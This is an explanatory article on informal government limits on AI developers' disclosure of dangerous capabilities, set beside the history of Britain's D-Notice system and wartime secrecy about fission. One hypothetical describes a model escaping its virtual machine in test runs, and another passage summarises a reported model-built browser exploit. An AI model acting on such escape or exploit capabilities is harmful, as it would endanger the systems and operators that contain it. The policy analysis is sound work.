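# Informal limits on what AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities

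## What informal limits on disclosure are, and what AI developers publish

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British government's testers until US authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico cited a senior US official and one other person, both unnamed, and neither the companies nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

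An informal limit on disclosure is a restriction that rests on a request, an understanding or the expectation of disfavour, rather than on a law or court order. Governments have put such limits on newspapers and scientists for more than a century. AI developers now face them because some of their models have capabilities that officials would rather keep from adversaries. But the companies compete with one another and gain by talking about what they have built, so it is unclear how long requests alone can restrain them.

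### What developers test and publish

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or assisting work on weapons. Many large developers write down in advance which capabilities would worry them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research were the most common concerns.

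OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

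A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Many people still use the older term "model card", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 such cards, found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The largest developers write much fuller cards. A developer can also publish a card for a model it has not released to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, and three weeks later the company was still holding the model back from the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

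Pre-deployment testing is the testing of a model by a government or outside body before its public release. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this by voluntary agreement. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name for it, CAISSI. Outside testers do not automatically see everything the developer knows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimal level of access, at which a developer might answer questions about its internal test results with only yes or no, and a more substantial level that includes details of the developer's methods. The paper also suggests that developers redact sensitive details, such as information about specific pathogens, where the test results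 do not depend on them.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Developers commonly offer access through their own servers instead, where they can monitor how people use the model and cut them off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take the capability back, and whoever runs the model depends on the documents that came with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller model card for these models, with entries for the earlier models that influenced the new one, the tools it can reach, and the human or AI feedback used in its safety training.

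A developer can also disclose something without publishing it. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff on their cyber models in classified sessions in April 2026. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standing arrangement for such disclosure. Developers would give details of current and coming training runs only to government, but would also share evidence of dangerous capabilities with other participating developers and independent experts. They would therefore share commercial secrets less widely than information about dangers, which is roughly the reverse of what a security official might want. Kolt and colleagues conceded that the categories overlap, since a description of a safeguard can also reveal how a developer builds its models.

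### Five things a developer can withhold

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model against virtual-machine software, which separates customers' programs on a shared server. The model breaks out of its virtual machine in 14 of 20 attempts, but only after engineers let it run a debugger and divide the work among copies of itself. When an official then phones and asks the company to keep quiet about the finding, the company has five decisions to make.

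| What is at stake | If the company publishes | If the company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The card states that the model can escape from virtual machines | The card mentions cyber tests in general terms |
| How strong it is | "14 of 20 attempts" | "Some attempts succeeded" |
| How testers brought it out | The debugger, the division of work, the flaw that the model used | A result with no set-up |
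| The model or tool itself | Anyone can use it | Only chosen partners can use it, or nobody |
| That someone asked for silence | A sentence about the official's call | No mention of the call |

Almost any combination is possible. The company could describe the escapes in full and not release the model. It could release the model and leave the escapes out of the card, and then the people who run shared servers would get no warning. It could count the 14 escapes in a total score for all cyber tests, which would report some of the strength but hide the capability. It could also do everything the official wanted and still tell the public that he had called.

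The separation has limits. Publishing a success rate for escapes reveals that escapes happen. Once a model is public, outsiders can look for the capability themselves, and if its weights are open, the developer cannot stop them.

Real cards combine these choices. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and described an attack on a widely used browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working exploit against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI also disclosed much of the set-up, which included web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subsidiary agents. It withheld the browser's name, the detailed configuration and the mechanics of the exploit because, it said, some systems might still lack a fix. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the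 finder first tells those who can fix a danger, then tells the public on an agreed timetable.

In the same card's public summary of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI stated that a longer internal report held details unsuitable for publication, including some that attackers could use. Anthropic also published some information and withheld the rest that month. It wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and linked its card to a redacted risk report. Developers can also describe a model's strength without giving a score. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a model that had not reached its developer's formal levels for cyber risk but had crossed an early-warning threshold for one of them.

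### From statute to self-restraint

Restrictions on disclosure run from law, through contract and request, to silence that nobody asked for.

Law includes statutes and the orders that officials issue under them. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) describes one such order from June 2026, citing Axios. Officials reportedly told Anthropic to withdraw two new models, and within hours the Commerce Department sent a letter that controlled who could use them and where. Statutes can also compel disclosure. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

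A contract binds both sides because they agreed to it, so a developer can sue an outside tester who signs a nondisclosure agreement and then publishes information it covers. Memoranda of understanding are harder to classify because they usually record what each side intends to do and give neither side much to enforce. CAISI has used them for its testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024 and which the government has since updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

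A limit on disclosure is informal if refusing to follow it would have no legal consequence in itself. Such limits can come from an unenforceable memorandum, a telephone call, or a letter that cites no legal power. They also include self-restraint, where a developer keeps quiet because it fears that officials would otherwise slow a review or cancel a contract.

A government can respond to a lawful refusal with powers it holds for other purposes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports two accounts. A White House official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not approve releases. Two unnamed sources told CNBC about lists of partners that would need explicit government approval. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the companies may have had no legal duty to submit their lists but had watched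 the administration block Anthropic's models only a month earlier.

Developers also hold things back for their own reasons, and the result can look the same from outside. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI chose to release its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers. Axios presented both as company decisions. In June OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction to a request from the US government.

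If a developer would have held a model back anyway, its compliance with a request to do so is little evidence that informal limits work. It is fairly clear that OpenAI would not have held GPT-5.6 back without the request, since it wrote in the same passage that it believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks.

Readers often cannot tell from the public record why a developer left out a detail. For example, one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to publish information on capabilities while taking care over both information hazards (facts that could help someone do harm) and commercially sensitive material. A detail missing under this policy could have been withheld for either reason. As a partial remedy, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that whoever reports a test should state which legal, procedural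 or strategic constraints limited publication, and how they dealt with the risk that some tests went unreported.

### Documented, reported, inferred

Some claims about informal limits have much stronger evidence than others. A claim here counts as documented if the request is public or if someone who made or received it has acknowledged it on the record. It is reported if journalists attribute it to unnamed people, and inferred if someone concluded it from what a developer or an agency left out.

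Claims can move up this scale quickly. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the GPT-5.6 request, citing one unnamed source, and OpenAI's card documented it the next day. Another claim took longer. On 11 May, Reuters noticed that a Commerce Department announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI was no longer on the department's website. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* carried the story, which included no explanation from the department or the White House, so an instruction from above was still only an inference. The following month, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down.

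Claims about a single episode can also differ in how well they are supported. It is documented that UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, because its director acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The White House's request to the companies is reported. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which adds weight, but the official is one more unnamed source. It is an inference that Anthropic withheld the model because of the request, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says only that this "appears" to be the case. Anthropic's own explanation was that only a set of US organisations could use the model.

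Unnamed sources often have a stake in the story, which can affect what they choose to tell journalists. Hindustan Times reported that some of the officials in the CAISI affair resented the growing influence of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

An unwritten norm is even harder to prove, because complying with it means not publishing something. Suppose that half of all cards leave out a given safety category for ordinary reasons. Even if every developer asked to omit the category did so, finding it missing could at most double the odds that someone had asked. An omission from one of the fuller cards is stronger evidence, and comparing successive cards can reveal it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones in this way. But developers also drop tests for ordinary reasons. OpenAI, for example,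 dropped two older cyber tests from Astra's card because models had come close to the maximum score.

The US government has withheld important documents that could settle some of these questions. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for evaluating models, and quoted a critic who complained of "secret, voluntary rules". The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

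As of early November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government asking a developer to cut a finding from a system card. In the closest case, Hindustan Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that CAISI was told in June to stop publishing its model assessments, but those were the government's own reports. The request that OpenAI acknowledged that month concerned who could use GPT-5.6, and OpenAI still published High ratings for the models in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A developer that agreed to cut a finding could also agree to keep the request quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no government has made such a request.

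## Britain's D-Notice committee

Since 1912, British officials have asked editors to keep military and intelligence details out of the news. They do this through a standing committee of officials and press representatives. Unlike the officials who have approached AI developers, the committee publishes its minutes. Its advisory notices have officially been called DSMA-Notices since 2015, after the Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, but most people still call them D-Notices.

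### How an editor gets advice

According to the DSMA Committee's *How the system works*, a senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee, and four government departments each have one member. Seventeen media members come from newspaper, magazine and book publishers' associations, the Press Association and the main broadcasters. A department that wants to add or change a notice sends a draft to the media members and can issue it as a DSMA-Notice only if they consent.

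The notices are written in general terms, so an editor often cannot tell whether a particular story falls under one. The committee therefore has a secretary and two part-time deputies, who take turns as the adviser on duty. A journalist describes the story in confidence to the adviser, who consults officials where necessary and says which details, if any, would damage national security. The editor can then accept all, some or none of the advice. In answer to *What powers do the DSMA-Notice Secretary/Committee have?*, the DSMA Committee says only "None, except those of argument and persuasion." The adviser cannot give rulings and can advise only on national security, and the advice does not apply to information that is already widely available.

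The advice is usually about details. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) gives an example. A journalist had discovered that military personnel at sensitive sites, including the naval base at Faslane, were uploading their running routes to the fitness app Strava, where an adversary could use them to identify the runners and their families. The journalist already planned to leave out the personal information, and the adviser asked them to also leave out anything that could reveal physical or electronic access to the sites.

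Officials can also start the process. After consulting the department concerned, the secretary can send all editors a letter about a specific matter, marked private and not for publication. Such letters are rare. The secretary sent none between October 2024 and April 2026, though he had one in draft at the end of that period. The DSMA Committee's *What is meant by 'slapping a D-Notice on' something?* calls that phrase very dated because the notices are permanent and do not concern particular incidents. This is true of the notices, but a letter to all editors about one matter comes close to what people mean by the phrase.

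Editors can legally reject the committee's advice, but publishing the story may still be illegal. Oxford University Press says the Official Secrets Act 1989 can enforce the duty of confidentiality that civil servants, members of the armed forces and some contractors owe to the state. In some circumstances the Act also makes it an offence to publish what such people leak. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Computing's *Tech giants refuse to engage with UK's military secrets board* reports that editors rarely refuse a notice, and quotes Politico's view that the threat of prosecution adds to the notices' influence.

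### From 1912 to the present notices

In August 1912 the Admiralty's senior civil servant met press representatives to discuss a joint committee on naval and military news in times of emergency. The Admiralty, War Office and Press Committee was formed later that year, and from January 1913 editors could refer doubtful items to the two departments for advice. Editors called the committee's letters and telegrams "Parkers", after Ernest Parke, who represented the London newspaper proprietors.

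The government disbanded the system before war broke out in 1939 and put press censorship under the Ministry of Information. After the war the chief press censor became secretary of the revived committee. Powerbase's *Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Notice System* adds that the press had insisted that the government supply the secretary and pay for distributing the notices. The secretary is still a civil servant paid from the Ministry of Defence's budget, although he works for both the government and the media, and the media's vice-chair helps choose him.

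In 1971 the committee cancelled its existing notices and replaced them with standing ones. According to Allison's *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, the name later changed in 1993 and 2015, the second time to reflect the inclusion of the intelligence services. The DSMA Committee's *The DSMA Notice System* lists five current notices.

| Notice | Information it covers |
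|---|---|
| 1 | Military plans, current operations and capabilities, including cyber activity |
| 2 | Nuclear, conventional and counter-terrorist weapons and equipment |
| 3 | The methods and activities of special forces and intelligence agencies, and communications and encryption techniques |
| 4 | Sensitive British and NATO installations |
| 5 | The identity, location and contact details of people in sensitive security work, and of their families |

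The stated purpose of every notice is to prevent "inadvertent" disclosure, so the system is meant for editors who do not realise that a detail is dangerous. It is less useful when an editor knows the government's view and wants to publish anyway, as in both of its best-known tests.

### The cable-vetting affair of 1967

On 21 February 1967 the Daily Express reported that the security authorities were routinely examining copies of cables and telegrams sent abroad from Britain. The committee's secretary, Colonel Sammy Lohan, had tried and failed to talk the reporter, Chapman Pincher, out of the story. The same day the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, told the House of Commons that the paper had breached two D-Notices.

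The Express denied it, and Wilson appointed a committee of three privy counsellors under Lord Radcliffe, a former judge, to investigate. The committee reported in June that the story was not inaccurate in any way that deserved criticism and had not breached the notices. The government rejected that conclusion in a white paper published alongside the report, and Lohan resigned.

The affair damaged trust because the two sides had different ideas of what a notice was. Editors saw it as guidance they could decline. Wilson treated a disputed reading of a notice as an offence, accused the paper of it in Parliament, and did not withdraw the accusation when an inquiry of his own choosing found otherwise. After that, an editor who consulted the secretary and then published risked public condemnation, even if the text of the notices supported the decision. Wilson's relations with the press soured,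 and he later counted the affair among his most damaging mistakes. Neither side abandoned the system, however. The government appointed a new secretary, and the standing notices followed four years later, in 1971.

### The Snowden disclosures of 2013

In June 2013 the Guardian began publishing stories based on classified documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. Some of them concerned GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The D-Notice committee, then called the Defence Press and Broadcasting Advisory Committee (DPBAC), gave its account of what followed in *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2013).

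The Guardian did not ask for advice before it published the first stories. The secretary, Air Vice-Marshal Andrew Vallance, told the committee that the paper, as a member of the Newspaper Publishers Association, had been obliged to ask for advice but not to follow it. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had feared that if he shared details of a story with the secretariat, the government might get an injunction to stop it. The committee's vice-chair, who led the media side, attributed this fear to a misunderstanding of how firmly the system was committed to confidentiality.

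On 7 June the secretariat sent all editors a letter reminding them of the existing notice on the intelligence services. The letter was not a new D-Notice, although Statewatch's *MoD serves news outlets with D notice over surveillance leaks* quotes the Guardian's description of it as a confidential D-Notice sent "in an attempt to censor coverage". The intelligence agencies wanted more such letters, but Vallance resisted because he thought editors would start to ignore them if they became common.

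In July officials threatened the Guardian with legal action unless it handed over or destroyed its copies of the documents. On 20 July its staff destroyed the hard drives in the basement of its London office while GCHQ technicians watched. Rusbridger, who revealed this in August, had told officials there were other copies abroad and that the paper would go on reporting from them, so destroying the drives kept nothing secret. The committee's minutes do not mention the destruction.

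Vallance told the committee that "towards the end of July" the Guardian began to seek and accept advice not to publish certain highly sensitive details. That was within days of the destruction. The legal threat may have helped bring the paper to the secretariat, in which case persuasion alone did not produce the change. The date of first contact is uncertain. Geoffrey Dodds, then a deputy secretary, later told Allison that the media organisations had made contact about two weeks after the first disclosures. In October 2013 Vallance told enquirers that the paper had been in touch about everything except its disclosures of 16 June. Perhaps there was some contact in late June and regular consultation only from late July.

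Relations then improved quickly. The DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2014) describe regular conversations between the secretariat and Guardian journalists. Because the Guardian was coordinating its stories with overseas partners, the advice also reached the New York Times and other publications outside the British system. The Guardian's deputy editor, Paul Johnson, joined the committee.

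But Vallance also conceded that the New York Times had been publishing the same details at the same time. Even if the Guardian had followed all the advice from the start, secret information about GCHQ could still have come out in New York and spread across the internet. The two sides also disagreed about how much harm publication could do. The vice-chair thought that much of what the Guardian had published was embarrassing to the government but not a real danger to national security.

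David Cameron, then Prime Minister, implied on 28 October that the government might use D-Notices and injunctions as "tougher measures" against the disclosures. Like Wilson, he spoke of the voluntary system as if it were compulsory, and the vice-chair complained that the government did not understand it either. The Ministry of Defence then commissioned a review of the system. The DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice review?* records that the government accepted most of the recommendations in full or in part but rejected an independent chair, who might have turned the advisory body into an arbitrator.

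### How often people ask

At the time of the Snowden stories, the secretariat was receiving more than a hundred enquiries and requests for advice every six months. It received 124 in the six months that ended in November 2013 and 126 in the next six. The DPBAC's *Amended Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2014) give 109 for the six months after that.

The numbers are now less than half as high. The DSMA Committee counted 40 requests between October 2024 and April 2025 and 59 in the following six months (DSMA Committee, 2025), then 52 in the six months to April 2026 (DSMA Committee, 2026).

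| Period | From the media | From officials | From the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 40 |
| April to October 2025 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 59 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 52 |

Journalists made only 58 of these 151 requests, or about three a month. In the most recent period, 14 of the 52 requests were about the notice system itself, while requests about special forces fell from 16 to 6. The secretary told the committee that fewer requests were about substantive issues, and the media members were surprised that there had not been more. Nobody asked for advice about cyber matters in any of the three periods, although the notices cover them and the committee had told the secretary to report on them at every meeting.

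A low count may mean that journalists are writing fewer stories of this kind, that they know the notices well enough not to ask, or that they are publishing without asking. The totals record only how often people consult the secretariat, so they don't show how often editors follow its advice.

### Internet companies

Google had a seat on the committee until 2013. Computing, drawing on an interview Dodds gave to Politico, reported that the company left after the Snowden disclosures because it thought the committee "was too linked to government". The system had been independent enough for British newspapers, but not for a company accused in the same disclosures of cooperating with Western intelligence agencies.

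No large internet company appears to have joined since. The government department responsible for media offered to arrange introductions in 2018, but they were delayed by the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data. The DSMA Committee (2018) named Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as the companies it had hoped to contact. Dodds, by then the secretary, suggested that social media companies could watch for sensitive posts as they already do for illegal content, and call him when they found one. He told Allison that the people he spoke to had understood the system but that the idea "never got movement further up the chain". He told Politico that the companies "won't have anything to do with us".

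The system would suit a social media company badly even if the company were willing to take part. The adviser speaks to editors before they publish, whereas a social media company usually sees a post only once it is public. Dodds said that networks such as Mastodon, which consist of many independently run servers, would be harder still because he would have nobody to call. The DSMA Committee's *Does the DSMA-Notice system apply to the Internet?* concedes that foreign newspapers and websites hosted overseas are beyond its influence. If an American outlet names a British soldier, the name becomes widely available, and the secretary can no longer ask British editors to leave it out.

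### The Afghan data leak

In August 2023 the Ministry of Defence learned that a spreadsheet with the details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain was circulating online. It listed more than 18,000 people who had helped British forces against the Taliban, according to the New Law Journal's *List put Afghans at risk of Taliban reprisal* (2025). A newspaper began to investigate, and the ministry went to court.

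On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a super-injunction, which forbade anyone to report the leak or the order's existence. ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* describes it as reportedly the first such order to bind the whole world and not just named parties. The High Court (2025) listed ten rounds of hearings over the next two years. The last ended on 15 July 2025, when Mr Justice Chamberlain discharged the order. The House of Commons Defence Committee (2025) later took evidence from journalists at the Independent, the Times and the Daily Mail, and its chair said many members had been shocked to learn of it.

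The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) describe the DSMA secretariat's small part in these events. A journalist asked the secretariat for advice, was advised against publication, and complied. The secretary said that his office had not been involved in the later discussions or the court application. The acting chair, a Ministry of Defence official, said that the government had gone to court because so many lives were at risk, and that the judge had imposed a super-injunction although the ministry had applied only for an ordinary injunction.

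The government already had a journalist's voluntary agreement but still wanted an order, possibly because the agreement covered only that journalist and any other outlet that found the spreadsheet could have published. In 2013 Rusbridger had feared that consulting the secretariat might lead to an injunction, and by the secretary's account the application in this case came after the advice. Nothing in the minutes suggests that the advice caused the application, and a newspaper alerts the ministry anyway when it asks for comment on a story. Still, another editor who knew of that sequence could reasonably hesitate before calling the secretariat.

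### For and against the system

Supporters say the committee asks editors to withhold little and leaves the decision to them. They can point to a story about weak fences at RAF airfields, prepared after protesters broke into the base at Brize Norton in June 2025. The secretary advised against showing where the gaps were, and the paper left out the airfields' names and locations and the parts of the pictures that showed vulnerable sections. Readers still learned that the fences were poor. The DSMA Committee's *What are the benefits of the DSMA-Notice system?* adds that negotiation is quicker and cheaper than legal action.

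But advice can keep more than a few details out of print. In the same six months, a journalist wrote about the methods intelligence agencies used to gather evidence against two men accused of spying for China. The failure to prosecute the men was of considerable public interest. The secretary advised against publishing any of the methods. The journalist submitted a second draft and received further comments, and the article did not appear. The committee's defenders could reply that the methods were the subject of the article, and that the journalist was free to run it.

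Critics call this self-censorship. In 2014 the committee's media vice-chair used the word approvingly, describing "a good level of self-censorship" about sensitive personal information. He was talking about hostages held by Islamic State, whose names the Foreign Office wanted to keep out of the British press even after American outlets had published them. He said that newspapers were in a competitive business and that some would understandably be reluctant to withhold what readers could find abroad. The Foreign Office's representative answered that an American report naming a British hostage attracted little interest, while a British report would set off a search for details about the family.

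It is hard to establish how often editors follow the committee's advice. Transcend Media Service's *Files Expose Britain's Secret D-Notice Censorship Regime* claims that nearly all advice leads to a dropped or altered story. Klarenberg cites figures from Ian Cobain's book *The History Thieves* (2016) that journalists submit 80 to 90% of the stories they suspect would interest the committee. Both pieces are openly hostile to the system, and a story counts as altered even if it loses only one sentence. The committee's evidence is also selective, because the secretary chooses which cases to describe. The journalists had complied in all three cases he described in November 2025. Editors do sometimes refuse. The Sunday Telegraph named a special forces sergeant, Danny Nightingale, against the secretary's advice, arguing that publication was in the public interest and that Nightingale did not object.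 The committee discussed whether to loosen the notice and left it unchanged. The secretary thought that only editors could judge the public interest.

The complaint that the committee is a club of established outlets is harder to answer. Trade associations and large broadcasters fill most of the media seats. Members meet at the Ministry of Defence, and after the April 2026 meeting they gathered informally in its Henry VIII cellars. Yet the media members do oppose officials. In 2013 they objected to a proposed link between the secretariat and the ministry's press office as a threat to the committee's independence, and in 2025 they protested against a plan to give armed police officers anonymity in court. These objections show that the media members are not docile, but small publishers and individual bloggers are still subject to notices that other people negotiated.

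Confidentiality is useful to editors but makes outsiders suspicious. Members of the public have written to the secretariat about supposed notices that hid child abuse or suppressed reports of protests. Vallance denied that any such notices existed, but he thought it rarely wise to refute such accusations because people took a denial as confirmation. The committee publishes minutes, but in March 2015 it removed three paragraphs from the November 2014 minutes. It added a note explaining that the discussion had been based on unfounded information and was unfair to the officials involved.

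The system also depends on officials being willing to tell the secretary what they want to protect. In 2026 a government department worried that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show classified decontamination techniques. The department had declined to take part in the production some 15 months earlier. It considered the matter too sensitive to explain to the secretariat, so the secretariat could not advise the producers. Members of the armed forces turned out to have filmed the footage, and it had been on the internet for years. Channel 4 broadcast the documentary.

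## Atomic secrecy in the United States, 1939–1945

In early 1939 a few physicists in New York tried to stop colleagues in several countries from publishing on nuclear fission, in case Germany used the results to build a bomb. Unlike the D-Notice system, their scheme involved no officials. It collapsed that April. A second attempt, begun in 1940, lasted through the war, and from 1943 the US government also asked newspapers and radio stations not to discuss atomic research.

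### Szilard's proposal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear weapons since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Weart, traces Szilard's campaign for secrecy through letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists correctly thought the reaction he had in mind was unworkable, and they disliked the idea of scientific secrecy.

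In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If this splitting, or fission, released more neutrons, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

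On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might make bombs possible, and said he would cable if physicists in America agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, concluded that Szilard had probably dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

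The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released.

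At the end of March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could be kept from military experts but agreed to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed. The organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

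The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American press service had reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard answered that this work concerned only neutrons emitted seconds after fission and revealed nothing important. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account published in 1945, Smyth says that Joliot refused, apparently because Americans had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away and that privately circulated manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, since as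 far as they knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. An appeal from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

### What the number revealed

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated about two, and the true figure is about 2.5.

The number of neutrons released per fission matters because some neutrons escape from the uranium and others enter nuclei without splitting them. A chain reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must split another nucleus, but if it releases 3.5, the middle of the French range, fewer than three in ten are enough. The first French paper had shown that a chain reaction was conceivable, and the second made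 it look likely.

Physicists in several countries then went to their governments. In Britain, George Thomson warned the authorities and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two others wrote independently to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It helped the Allies as well as Germany, because the British research it set off later contributed to the Allied bomb.

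One refusal was enough to end the agreement because a laboratory's silence achieved little unless the others were silent too. If Joliot published the number of neutrons released per fission, the Columbia physicists could not keep it from Germany, but they could lose the credit for finding it. Szilard argued that they should hold out anyway, because Joliot would be unable to read their results while they could read his, and would eventually have to join them. George Pegram, the senior physicist whom Fermi had asked to decide, thought secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

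### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act, and proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications that could have established their reputations. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

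Some scientists were already withholding results. Szilard had withheld a paper on how a reactor might work, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret when Pegram later asked him to. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, could be turned into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

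This method relied on authors recognising which results were dangerous. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, neptunium. That was the first step in Turner's route to plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission, and they could not have learned of it from Turner's paper because it was unpublished. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

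Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then started to organise a more formal system. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of a division of the National Research Council, while Weart places it around the start of June. Perhaps Breit raised the idea in April and began writing to editors in June. The council set up a committee to review papers in every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

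When editors were unsure about a fission paper, they sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to the other members of the subcommittee, who included Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it. They approved harmless papers and shared sensitive ones with a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to Inference (2021), two letters from Glenn Seaborg's group on the discovery of plutonium were not published until after the war.

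Smyth wrote that the arrangement was "purely voluntary" and praised the scientists' "complete cooperation". Weart says that physicists ran it without government participation, which is slightly too strong, because Lyman Briggs, a member of Breit's subcommittee, directed the federal Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee.

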